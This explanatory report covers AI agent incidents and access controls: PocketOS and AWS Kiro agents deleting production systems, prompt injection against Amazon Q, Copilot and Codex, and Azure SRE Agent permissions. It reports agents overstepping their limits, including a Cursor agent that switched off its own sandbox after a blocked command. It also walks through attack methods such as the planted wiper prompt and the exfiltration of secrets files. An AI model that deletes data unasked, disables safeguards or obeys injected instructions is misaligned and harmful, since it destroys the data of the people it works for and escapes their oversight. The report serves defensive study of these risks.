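In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during security tests. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The PocketOS agent may have similarly mistaken a live system for a safe one, but Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, while nobody had told the PocketOS agent that the volume was safe to delete.

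### The model, the founder or the provider

Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway, and leaves the model's share of responsibility for a later article. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had called an old part of the API that lacked the usual delay. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames the loss on PocketOS giving an agent access to production, and TechSpot makes a similar criticism.

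That criticism is only partly fair. By Crane's account, the agent was working in staging and got into production on its own. But PocketOS had left a powerful token in a readable file and had no recent backup outside Railway. Railway had already documented that wiping a volume deleted its backups, so PocketOS could have known about that risk.

Nobody had asked the model to delete anything, so its own decision started the chain of events. A newer model might well have stopped at the mismatched credential, since Anthropic's later models fail the company's test of destructive actions much less often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. But agents now carry out many thousands of tasks, so even a very low failure rate would produce some deletions. A better model also would not have helped antjanlaban.

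The strongest case is against Railway's API, because a customer had lost data through it without an agent, as far as the forum thread shows, and because Railway closed the gap within a week. Replit's shared database was a similar fault. In both cases, the provider could protect every customer with one change, rather than leaving each to discover the danger separately. But providers can't foresee every route to data loss. A recent copy that the agent couldn't reach would have saved docrocket-mad's bookings, whereas Railway's delay and disaster backups would not have.

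## The AWS outage linked to the Kiro coding agent

In December 2025, an outage linked to Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on Amazon's cloud. Kiro had the permissions of the engineer using it, whereas the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found its token in a file. Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025, sells it to customers and pushes its own staff to use it.

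### Two accounts

The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report. Amazon published a rebuttal within a day and gave reporters further details.

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
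| Extent | A system that customers use | Cost Explorer only, in one of two regions in mainland China |
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Role of AI | Kiro's choice led to the outage | A coincidence; any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem |
| Second incident | One involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools | None at AWS |

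Both sides agree that an engineer with overly broad access was using Kiro and that Cost Explorer failed. Amazon stresses that the outage was small. It affected one of the 39 regions where AWS has data centres, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't include the outage's length, so 13 hours is the only figure available.

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. The evidence for the deletion therefore comes from unnamed people. The deletion probably did happen, since Amazon sharply disputed other details and had good reason to deny this one if it could.

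The dispute over the second incident is mostly about where it happened. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon. But the Financial Times quoted a senior AWS employee who said "we" had seen at least two production outages, both small and "entirely foreseeable", after engineers let an agent fix a problem without intervening. Neither side has described what failed in the second incident, so it adds little to the evidence.

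### How an agent gets an engineer's role

When an engineer logs in to a cloud provider, the computer usually stores temporary credentials that other programs on it, including a coding agent, can use. In security guidance from April 2026, AWS says that developers choose which credentials an agent gets, and often give it an administrator, shared or even production role because they already have that role.

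Suppose an engineer at the furniture shop logs in to the cloud as an administrator, then asks an agent to repair the sales report. The agent decides to delete a server and runs the command. The cloud provider's command-line program attaches the engineer's credentials to the request, so the agent acts as an administrator even though nobody at the shop decided to make it one. The provider confirms that administrators may delete servers, then deletes it. Its records will probably name the engineer.

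According to the Financial Times, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. Amazon replied that the engineer had too much access, which is consistent with that account, since Kiro would have had the same excess access.

Amazon pointed out that Kiro asks the user before taking any action by default. But AWS's Kiro documentation page *Managing tool permissions* lists a command that trusts one tool for the rest of a session and another that trusts all of them at once. Whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned off the prompts affects who was at fault. If the engineer approved it, a person saw the command and made a mistake. If the prompts were off, nobody saw the command, which is closer to what the AWS employee described. Even with the prompts on, Kiro would have asked only the engineer, who may have had the same misunderstanding, and not a colleague.

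### Permissions that depend on judgment

A role with broad permissions can be reasonable for a careful person. AWS's guidance gives the example of an administrator who is allowed to perform every operation on stored files, including deletion. This works because the administrator recognises production data and thinks before deleting it. An agent with the same role lacks that judgment and can make thousands of requests in seconds.

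In the Cost Explorer outage, the agent's speed probably mattered less than the lack of a pause before the deletion, because a person could have deleted the environment about as quickly. An engineer about to delete a live environment would normally check who was using it or mention it to someone. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* notes that people stop or ask when something looks unusual, whereas agents may miss an unstated limit or an ambiguity that is obvious to a person.

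AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, according to the Financial Times, but the engineers in both incidents didn't need that approval. A gap like this can exist for years without causing problems if engineers ask each other for approval anyway, but an agent without information about that custom won't follow it.

Kiro reportedly chose to delete and recreate an environment, which can be a reasonable repair in testing. Engineers often keep a written description of an environment's servers and settings, from which software can rebuild it, so recreating a faulty test environment can be quicker than finding the fault. In production, though, customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

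### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon is right about permissions. If the role had lacked permission to delete the environment, the server would have refused the request, regardless of who or what sent it. Large outages can also happen without an AI agent. In October 2025, AWS had a 15-hour outage that disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company blamed a bug in its automation software. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production without peer review, "AI or not".

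But that any tool *could* have caused the outage doesn't show that every tool was equally likely to. The expected number of such outages is roughly

changes made × chance that a change is destructive × chance that nothing stops it

Better permissions reduce the last of these. Amazon's argument leaves the other two open.

The chance that a change is destructive should differ between tools. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone wrote that command into it, whereas an agent chooses its commands as it runs. AWS itself says in the April guidance that engineers can read a traditional program and list every request it will make, but can't do this for an agent, so they should assume that it might use any permission it has. That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's treatment of Kiro as one developer tool among many, though both positions lead to roles with narrower permissions. Agents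 also differ from one another. Anthropic's newer models, for example, fail its test of destructive actions far less often than its older ones.

Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It may be right, but it gave no numbers. The useful comparison would be between agents and people doing similar work, measured in failures per thousand production changes.

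Even if the two rates were equal, agents could still cause more outages by making more changes. If one change in 10,000 takes down a service, a team that makes 1,000 changes a month can expect an outage about every ten months. If agents raise that to 5,000, the team can expect one about every two months. Amazon's use of agents was probably growing, since Engadget reports that the company's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro.

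An outage can involve both user error and AI error. Someone gave the engineer too much access, Kiro apparently chose a destructive repair, and AWS didn't require anyone else to review it. "User error" is also a rather narrow name for the excessive access and the missing review, because a company is responsible for its roles and approval rules, and Amazon's own remedy was a new company rule.

### Peer review for production access

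After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and, according to The Decoder, trained its staff. Under such a rule, an engineer needs a colleague's approval before working on a live system, and so does any agent using that engineer's permissions. AWS can apply the rule without having to detect whether an agent is involved.

How well peer approval works depends on what the colleague approves, which Amazon's statement doesn't specify. If the colleague had approved an hour of access to repair Cost Explorer, Kiro could still have deleted the environment during that hour. Requiring approval for each command would have let the colleague see the deletion command before it ran, but the colleague would also have had to read every harmless command before it.

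Waiting for a reviewer's approval slows an agent down. Agents in the Incident-Arena tests typically began the right repair within a few minutes. If a reviewer needs fifteen minutes to notice a request, understand it and reply, most of the repair time is spent waiting, and the wait could be much longer at night. The delay hardly matters for routine work, but it removes much of an agent's advantage during an outage. Amazon's statements don't include the actual delay.

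Too many approval requests also tire reviewers, as with confirmation prompts, and AWS warns that the blame then shifts to people "placed in a position to fail". It recommends that people make the final decision on high-consequence actions, such as changes to valuable production data, and leave routine ones to the agent. A company should record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and the outcome. If the record for one type of operation is good, the company can start reviewing those operations afterwards instead of approving them beforehand.

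Developers who distrust AI-generated code don't always review it. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% didn't trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing. The survey came from SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool, and it covered code that AI writes rather than commands it runs on live systems.

### Outages in Amazon's online shop

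Amazon tightened some of its rules again in March 2026, after failures in its retail business. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* puts the reported losses at 120,000 orders on March 2 and 6.3 million on March 5. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, someone removed the reference before the meeting where managers were to discuss it.

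Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that AI-written code caused none of them, and that AWS was not involved. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. By this account, the tool didn't need permission to change anything. An agent with only read access can still contribute to an outage if an engineer with more access follows its advice. Peer review would have caught the mistake only if the reviewer knew the wiki was wrong.

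Accounts of the new rules conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. Internal documents reported by several outlets describe broader rules that, for 90 days, required engineers changing about 335 critical retail systems to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction". Amazon's denial is compatible with these rules if they applied to all critical changes, whether or not engineers used AI.

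Extra approvals mean experienced staff spend more of the day reviewing and less building. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* notes that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025, and quotes a longstanding employee who called the daily workload "untenable". If reviewers are that busy, they are more likely to approve changes without reading them properly.

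By October, Amazon's engineering leaders were reluctant to set written rules for AI. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo to the company's software engineers. It predicts that any definition of good AI-assisted practice will look outdated within a year, and tells them to judge their work by its long-term results. That may be sensible for writing code, but it is less helpful for production access, where a bad result may be an outage that a rule would have prevented.

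### Different rules for the same role

Peer review slows people as well as agents. A company could instead let an engineer keep a broad role and restrict it only when an agent is using it. In March 2026, AWS introduced two labels, called context keys, that let customers do this. When an agent works through one of the MCP servers that AWS runs, the server attaches the labels to every request it passes on, and the agent can't leave them off. The customer can then write a rule that refuses labeled deletion requests, which stops the agent from deleting the environment but still lets the engineer delete it by hand with the same role.

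AWS's guidance acknowledges, however, that a coding agent with a command line can bypass these controls by sending requests directly, without the MCP server. Those requests carry no label. An agent might well try this after a request is refused. AWS therefore also recommends creating narrower roles for agents, with a cap on their permissions that applies however a request is sent. Such a cap would have stopped Kiro from deleting the environment if the engineer had given it one of those roles.

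## Hostile text read by agents that hold credentials

Neither account of the Cost Explorer outage involves an attacker. But outsiders can also exploit an agent's access through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the web pages, support tickets and software packages it reads. These instructions may lead an agent to delete a live environment even if it would never do so otherwise.

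Prompt injection works because the harness puts the user's request and whatever the agent has read into the same prompt. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, point out that a language model has no reliable way to tell instructions from data. If the model obeys instructions that an outsider put in the text, the agent acts with its user's rights. According to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026), Mozilla researchers demonstrated an attack in which an agent setting up an unfamiliar project gave the attacker control of the developer's computer, with all of the developer's privileges.

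### Private data, outside text and a way out

An agent can leak a company's data if it has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, the infrastructure engineer Gold (2026) admits to running agents with all three.

A hostile delivery note could get the furniture shop's agent to send the customer list to an outside address only if the agent can read the note, access the list and reach that address. The shop could prevent the theft by removing any one of these abilities, but all three are useful for ordinary work.

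| What the theft needs | How the shop could remove it | What the agent could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Show the agent orders without names or addresses | Investigate a fault that affects one customer |
| Outside text | Keep delivery notes and web pages out of the prompt | Read customers' complaints or look up an error message |
| A way to send data out | Block outgoing connections | Download packages or use outside services |

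Destroying data requires less access than stealing it, because an agent that reads hostile text needs only permission to delete files, not a way to send data out. In July 2025, an intruder altered one of Amazon's products to include a prompt meant to destroy data.

### The prompt planted in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, has an extension for VS Code, a widely used code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports that someone submitted a change to the extension's public code on July 13 and that a malicious prompt went out in version 1.84.0 on July 17. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the prompt instructed the assistant to delete files on the user's computer, along with stored data, servers and user accounts in the user's AWS cloud.

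AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the intrusion to a GitHub token held by the system that builds the extension. The token's scope was too broad, much like that of the Railway token at PocketOS. The intruder used it to add code to the repository, and the release process included that code automatically. The prompt reached customers, but a syntax error in the intruder's code kept it from running, and AWS says the code changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS then replaced the token and released a clean version.

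The person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had received administrator credentials "on a silver platter". Johnivan (2025) reports in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* that the motive was to warn users about the product's security. The extension had over 964,000 installations in total, but AWS's bulletin doesn't include the number of people who received version 1.84.0.

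The code never ran, so nobody knows whether the model would have followed the instructions. Keeping agents away from strangers' web pages isn't enough to protect a company from hostile text, since this text arrived inside the assistant. A read-only cloud role would have stopped the assistant from deleting the servers, but not local files.

### Copilot and a file of production secrets

*Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the security company Adversa AI got an agent to send out private data in October 2026. The researchers ran GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, in autopilot mode, which lets it work without stopping for approval, and asked it to read a web page containing hostile instructions. Their server received the contents of `.env.prod` 28 seconds later. Many projects use a file of this name to store the passwords and keys for their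 production systems. Nothing on the screen showed that the agent had sent the file.

One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, and two others refused. Copilot can select the model automatically, and Adversa says users with this setting don't see which one they get. A company could therefore test the agent with a model that refuses and later run it with one that carries out the attack.

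GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability, telling The Register that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. The test also relied on autopilot mode and on production secrets stored where the agent could read them, so GitHub is right that a user could have made safer choices. But coding agents routinely read web pages, and someone opening the same page in a normal browser wouldn't expect to lose a file of passwords. A developer also has no practical way to check each page for hostile instructions before the agent reads it.

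Other suppliers have made similar arguments. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft rejected reports of flaws in their coding tools' browsers because the user had agreed to trust the project. Gal Weizman of Forever Security, which reported the flaws, replied that an agent is unusable in a project it doesn't trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic did accept a report that another security company filed a day after Forever's.

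Suppliers also disagree about how serious these flaws are. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how researchers used text on GitHub to extract keys from several companies' agents. Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent critical. GitHub at first called the flaw in Copilot a known design limitation, then reopened the report and paid $500 for it.

The classification matters because suppliers normally fix what they call a vulnerability. If GitHub considers web pages the user's responsibility, a company that uses Copilot has to limit the agent's access itself.

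### How often models obey

Gold trusts agents with secrets partly because the strongest models are hard to trick, and wouldn't have given older models so much access. Measurements from 2026 only partly support this.

Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub for text that agents receive but the site doesn't display to people. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted a project's own agents for sorting issues, reviewing code or running tests. The researchers replayed all 43 attacks against five models. The attacks worked on only one, a small, fast model, against which 19% succeeded. None succeeded once the researchers stripped out the hidden comments.

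That is reassuring about the attacks people currently attempt in this form. But a company with thousands of tickets to sort might well choose a small, fast model to save money, and outsiders can write in those tickets.

Most of the hidden text wasn't hostile. Two-thirds of it came from projects that used it as markers to coordinate their own agents, for example to record which agent had claimed a task. But anyone who can comment can imitate these markers, and in ten projects some markers recorded approvals or bypassed checks. An agent that relies on such a marker could treat a stranger's comment as permission.

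*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios, 15 of which involved coding agents. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Every model failed at least sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

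Even a 0.5% success rate means one success in every 200 attempts, and successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts. Real attackers would usually find it harder, because the participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

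A more recent test had much worse results. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever Security found a file of hostile instructions on a customer's computer and tried it on OpenAI's Codex, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious one. Codex followed the instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code was harder to fool, but about half the time it followed a different file that the researchers had written, which let them take over the user's account.

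Forever sells security software, so it has reason to publicise such results. Its rates aren't comparable with the competition's, because Forever repeated attacks that worked, while the competition's rates include every failed idea. But an attacker who finds one text that works can use it on many companies, so Forever's higher rates may better reflect the danger from a skilled attacker. Gold uses both Codex and Claude.

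### Secrets kept in a vault

Gold accepts the risk because agents are much more useful with production access. They can investigate an outage, read the logs, deploy a fix and check that it worked, which Gold would otherwise have to do. Gold compares this with giving access to an inexperienced colleague, who might also fall for a fraudulent email. The comparison is reasonable, but text that fools one copy of a model will probably fool many others. Gold also limits this trust to agents working on a company's own code, and calls opening a random GitHub project with that much access a "very bad idea".

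Gold's agents get most of their secrets from a vault, a program that stores passwords and keys and supplies them by name. If the furniture shop's agent needs to query the stock database, it writes a command containing the name `STOCK_DB_PASSWORD` instead of the password. When the command runs, the vault passes the real password to the database program. The model reads the result of the query, but the password never enters its prompt.

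Keeping secrets in a vault prevents a lot of accidental copying. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public Claude Code settings files. When a developer permanently approved a command, Claude Code saved the whole command in a settings file, including any password, and some of those files ended up on GitHub. With a vault, the saved command would have contained only the secret's name.

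A vault can also prevent deliberate theft of a key, but only if the agent can't open it. Gold's agents can read the values directly if they need to, so a hijacked agent could do the same. (The vault comes from Clor, where Gold works, so this isn't a neutral recommendation.) A stricter design uses a proxy, a separate program that adds the password outside the agent's reach. Here is what would happen if the shop's agent obeyed a hostile instruction under each arrangement:

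| Hostile instruction | Password in a file the agent can read | Password the agent can use but not read |
|---|---|---|
| Send out the database password | The attacker can use it until the shop changes it | The agent has no password to send |
| Send out the customer list | The attacker gets the list | The attacker gets the list |
| Delete the orders | The orders are gone | The orders are gone |

Someone who has copied a key may be able to use it from another computer long after the organization has shut the agent down. If the key stays hidden, the attacker has to work through the agent, where the organization can log the requests and cut them off. Until it does, the attacker has all the access that the key gives. Gold also notes that an agent with administrator access to a production server can destroy the system without seeing the key.

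### Limits on where an agent can send data

Limiting the agent's outgoing connections might keep the customer list inside the shop, which hiding the password doesn't do. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) announced settings for Copilot CLI that list the web addresses the agent may or may not contact. The rules also apply to command-line programs such as curl and wget. A short list of permitted addresses would probably have stopped Adversa's test, because neither the hostile page nor the researchers' server would have been on it. The list would also have blocked most of the agent's web lookups.

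Such a list doesn't help if the attacker can read something the agent is allowed to write to. In the tests that Techzine describes, GitHub's Copilot agent ran behind a network firewall and a scanner for secrets, and four credentials still got out through GitHub itself. The firewall couldn't block GitHub because a coding agent has to send its work there. The shop would have the same problem if its agent could e-mail customers. It would need to control the recipients and content of each message, as well as which servers the agent may contact.

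The agent's access to the company's internal network also needs limits. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex can connect to a private network through Tailscale's software. Heaton quotes Tailscale's warning that, by default, Codex "could reach nearly everything" on that network. Tailscale recommends giving the agent its own identity and rules so it doesn't inherit the access of whoever set it up.

An agent may also try to get around a limit. In Forever's test of Cursor, a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do on the computer, blocked a hostile command. Help Net Security reports that the agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the hostile page contained no instruction to do so. A company should therefore enforce its limits on outgoing data somewhere the agent can't change them, such as on the network. Those limits wouldn't stop an agent from following an instruction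 to delete the orders, because deleting them doesn't require sending data to an outside address. To prevent that, the shop would still depend on a narrow role or on a person's approval before the agent acts.

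## How Azure SRE Agent is given access

Roles and human approval limit what Azure SRE Agent can do. Microsoft made the agent generally available in March 2026 to investigate and repair faults in systems on Azure, its cloud. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the agent can do anything a person can do with Azure's command-line program. What it may do on a particular system depends on the access granted by the company using it, and Microsoft publishes the rules for that access.

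### A separate identity for the agent

When a company creates an agent, Azure also creates a managed identity for it, which is an account for software. Azure issues short-lived tokens to this account, so nobody has to store a password for it. The identity has its own roles, whereas Kiro worked with the permissions of the engineer using it. A company can therefore give the agent less access than its engineers have, and the company's records can show whose identity was used to make a change.

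Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* explains that the identity can do nothing until someone assigns it one or more resource groups. A resource group is a folder of related resources, such as an application and its storage. It belongs to a subscription, a larger account that may contain most of a company's systems. The company then chooses between two levels of access:

- Reader lets the agent see resources, logs and performance data. It is the default.
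- Privileged adds roles that let the agent make changes, such as restarting or scaling an application.

Azure chooses the Privileged roles based on what the resource group contains. If the furniture shop kept checkout-v2 and the orders database in one group, an agent that only needed to restart the checkout would probably get the right to change the database too. The shop could avoid this by choosing Reader and adding one narrower role by hand, or by moving the database to another group.

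The person who installs the agent needs far broader permissions than the agent does. In its onboarding advice from the preview period, Microsoft says the installer needs permission to assign roles across the whole subscription.

The agent's tokens are well protected. Microsoft's *Security overview* describes a separate service that holds them and passes one to each command as it runs, so they never enter the model's prompt. Microsoft says this makes credential theft "structurally impossible". That seems fair for the tokens this service manages, but a company can also connect its source code to the agent, and old code often contains passwords. As with Gold's vault, hiding a token also doesn't stop a misled agent from using the access that token gives.

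### Who can ask and who can approve

Permissions determine whether the agent can make a change, and the run mode determines whether it asks first. In Review mode, the agent investigates, proposes a repair and waits for a person to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the repair and then reports what it did.

Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* lists four roles for the people who work with the agent. Readers can only look at its work. Standard Users can ask it to investigate or act. Authors write response plans, which set out how the agent should handle a type of incident. Administrators approve the agent's actions, and whoever creates the agent becomes an Administrator.

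A new agent starts in Review mode, but response plans and scheduled tasks start in Autonomous mode, according to Microsoft's *Run Modes*. The setting on the plan or task overrides the agent's setting. A company could therefore see "Review" on the agent's settings page, add a response plan without changing its default, and have an agent that acts on that plan's incidents without asking. The default for response plans is an odd choice, since Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents.

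The division of roles also has a gap, because users who can't approve actions may still be able to make the agent act without approval. An Author can't approve a restart but can write a response plan, and Microsoft documents no rule that stops an Author from leaving the plan in Autonomous mode. A Standard User can't approve actions but can edit scheduled tasks. When a Standard User creates a task through the API, Microsoft limits the task's mode to the agent's general setting, but it doesn't repeat this check when someone edits the task. As described, a Standard User could rewrite an Administrator's Autonomous task, and the agent would follow the new instructions with its own permissions.

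Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with few rights gets it to use its greater rights for them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and has permission to write to any file. Someone outside the privileged IT team asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall's logs. The agent installs the update and deletes the logs.

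### Restarting a failing application

Suppose the furniture shop's rented cloud is Azure and checkout-v2 keeps running out of memory. An engineer with the Standard User role asks the agent to fix it, and the agent decides to restart it. What happens next depends on the agent's level of access and its mode.

| | Reader | Privileged |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The agent asks an Administrator to lend it their rights, then restarts the application with them | The agent asks an Administrator to approve, then restarts the application with its own rights |
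| Autonomous | The agent asks an Administrator to lend it their rights, then restarts the application with them | The agent restarts the application and reports that it has done so |

(Microsoft's *Run modes*, a second version of the page on modes, tabulates only two of these four cases for changes. The other two follow from its descriptions of the modes and the borrowing of rights.)

A Reader agent cannot do the restart on its own in any mode. If the checkout fails at 3 a.m., a Reader agent in Autonomous mode can find the cause, but customers have to wait until an Administrator is available. Only a Privileged agent in Autonomous mode can both find the cause and do the restart on its own.

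An Administrator can lend the agent rights for the restart only if they have the right to restart checkout-v2 themselves. But they need only the Administrator role to approve a Privileged agent's restart, because the agent uses its own rights. A manager with that role who couldn't restart the application directly could have the agent do it.

Microsoft's example of an approval request names the application, gives high memory use as the reason and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. That is enough information to decide whether to approve a restart. A similar request to raise the checkout's connection limit would be less useful, because the Administrator would also need to know about the warehouse scanners, and the agent can't mention a rule it has never seen.

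People under pressure may also approve a quick repair over a safer one. In a demonstration on Microsoft's community blog, an application has lost its connection to a database, and the agent offers three repairs. The fastest opens the database to public connections and lets in any service running on Azure. The agent labels it suitable for restoring service quickly outside production, and recommends a slower, stricter option for production systems. The person chooses the fastest, which is reasonable in a demonstration, but someone whose customers are waiting for a repair would have even more reason to choose it.

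### Borrowed rights

Microsoft's "on-behalf-of" flow lets the agent temporarily use an Administrator's rights. The agent first tries the restart with its own identity, and Azure denies the request. The agent then shows the command and asks to run it again with the Administrator's credentials. If the Administrator clicks "Grant permissions", the agent receives a token that lets it act as that person. Only an Administrator with a work or school account can grant these permissions.

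Microsoft's pages conflict over how long the agent keeps a person's permissions. *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* states that the agent goes back to its own identity after the operation and doesn't keep the person's permissions, and the security overview states that the agent doesn't cache credentials after completion. But the more detailed *Agent Permissions* page states that Azure encrypts the token and stores it with the record of the approval. In a "deep investigation", the agent reuses the token for every operation until the investigation ends. It can't use the token in other tasks or sessions.

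The descriptions could be consistent if "completion" means the end of the whole investigation, but an Administrator who read only the shorter ones would expect to grant rights for one restart. A company should plan for the agent to hold those rights throughout the investigation. During that time, the agent may also read logs and tickets written by outsiders, and a hostile instruction in one of them would reach it while it has an Administrator's rights.

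The Australian Signals Directorate warns about a similar weakness in systems that check permission once and keep relying on the answer, and prefers a new check each time the agent acts. The shop could get closer to that by requesting the restart as a separate task after the investigation. It could also have Administrators lend rights from accounts that can change only a few systems, which would reduce the risk if the agent kept those rights for a long time.

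### What a Reader agent can still change

A Reader agent can still make some changes. Both versions of Microsoft's permissions page list the Monitoring Contributor role, which every agent gets at either level. It lets the agent acknowledge and close alerts and update monitoring settings. This role covers the whole subscription, while the agent's other standard roles apply to the chosen resource groups.

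Microsoft grants this access so that the agent can close an alert once it has dealt with the problem. But if the furniture shop assigns only the checkout's resource group to a Reader agent, the agent can also close alerts about a warehouse system elsewhere in the same subscription, or change the settings that produce them, even though it can't restart that system. In Review mode, an Administrator should see a request before the agent changes a monitoring setting. In Autonomous mode, the agent doesn't need to ask because it already has the permission. Agents in UnderSpecBench also exceeded their scope most often on shared monitoring controls.

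The shop could keep the checkout in its own subscription so that the role couldn't reach anything else. Microsoft recommends a dedicated subscription or resource group for trials, but only the subscription would limit the role's reach here.

A company can add individual roles to the agent's identity, but both pages state that it can remove only entire resource groups, not individual permissions. Microsoft's *Manage permissions* also describes switching a group from Privileged back to Reader. If the agent restarts services well but scales them badly, the company can take away both abilities or neither. Azure's general access controls normally let an owner delete any single role from an account, so there may be a workaround, but Microsoft's pages on the agent don't describe one.

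A company can also restrict the agent's tools with Tool Access Policies, which allow a tool, block it or require approval for it. These policies override the run mode. A policy could block scaling while leaving restarts available, for example. Only the agent's software would enforce that limit, so the agent would still have permission to scale.

### Messages and outgoing connections

Review mode requires approval only for changes to Azure. An agent in this mode can still send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval, unless the company adds a rule for those tools.

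Those could be used to steal data. An agent that reads private logs and customers' messages and can email anyone has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta", even if an Administrator approves its restarts.

Microsoft's *Network integration* lists three modes for the agent's outgoing connections and makes "Unrestricted" the default. It recommends that mode only for short-term development or testing without sensitive data, and recommends routing production traffic through the company's own virtual network. The security overview describes a proxy that limits the agent's code to known services, which is hard to reconcile with an unrestricted default. A company should check which mode is set before it connects a live system.

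### People who approve nearly everything

Review mode protects a system only if Administrators reject bad proposals. The best data on this comes from Claude Code, which long asked users before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

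Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

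Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second model checks each action and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

These results probably make human approval look worse than it would be for Azure SRE Agent. The testers were working on someone else's code in a test environment, so they had nothing of their own to lose. They also faced a stream of minor requests, whereas an Administrator might see only a few proposed repairs a day. Users seem to read bigger, rarer requests more carefully, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, it advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and its earlier article reports that auto mode missed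 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A company therefore can't assume that an engineer who reviews an agent's code carefully will also check its commands carefully.

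Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review. This is only an association, and people who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and have more requests to get through. Still, the finding gives little support to the idea that warning staff about past accidents will make them read requests more carefully.

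The sample doesn't represent developers in general. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly. The 61% could also include people who skip review only for harmless actions, such as reading a file.

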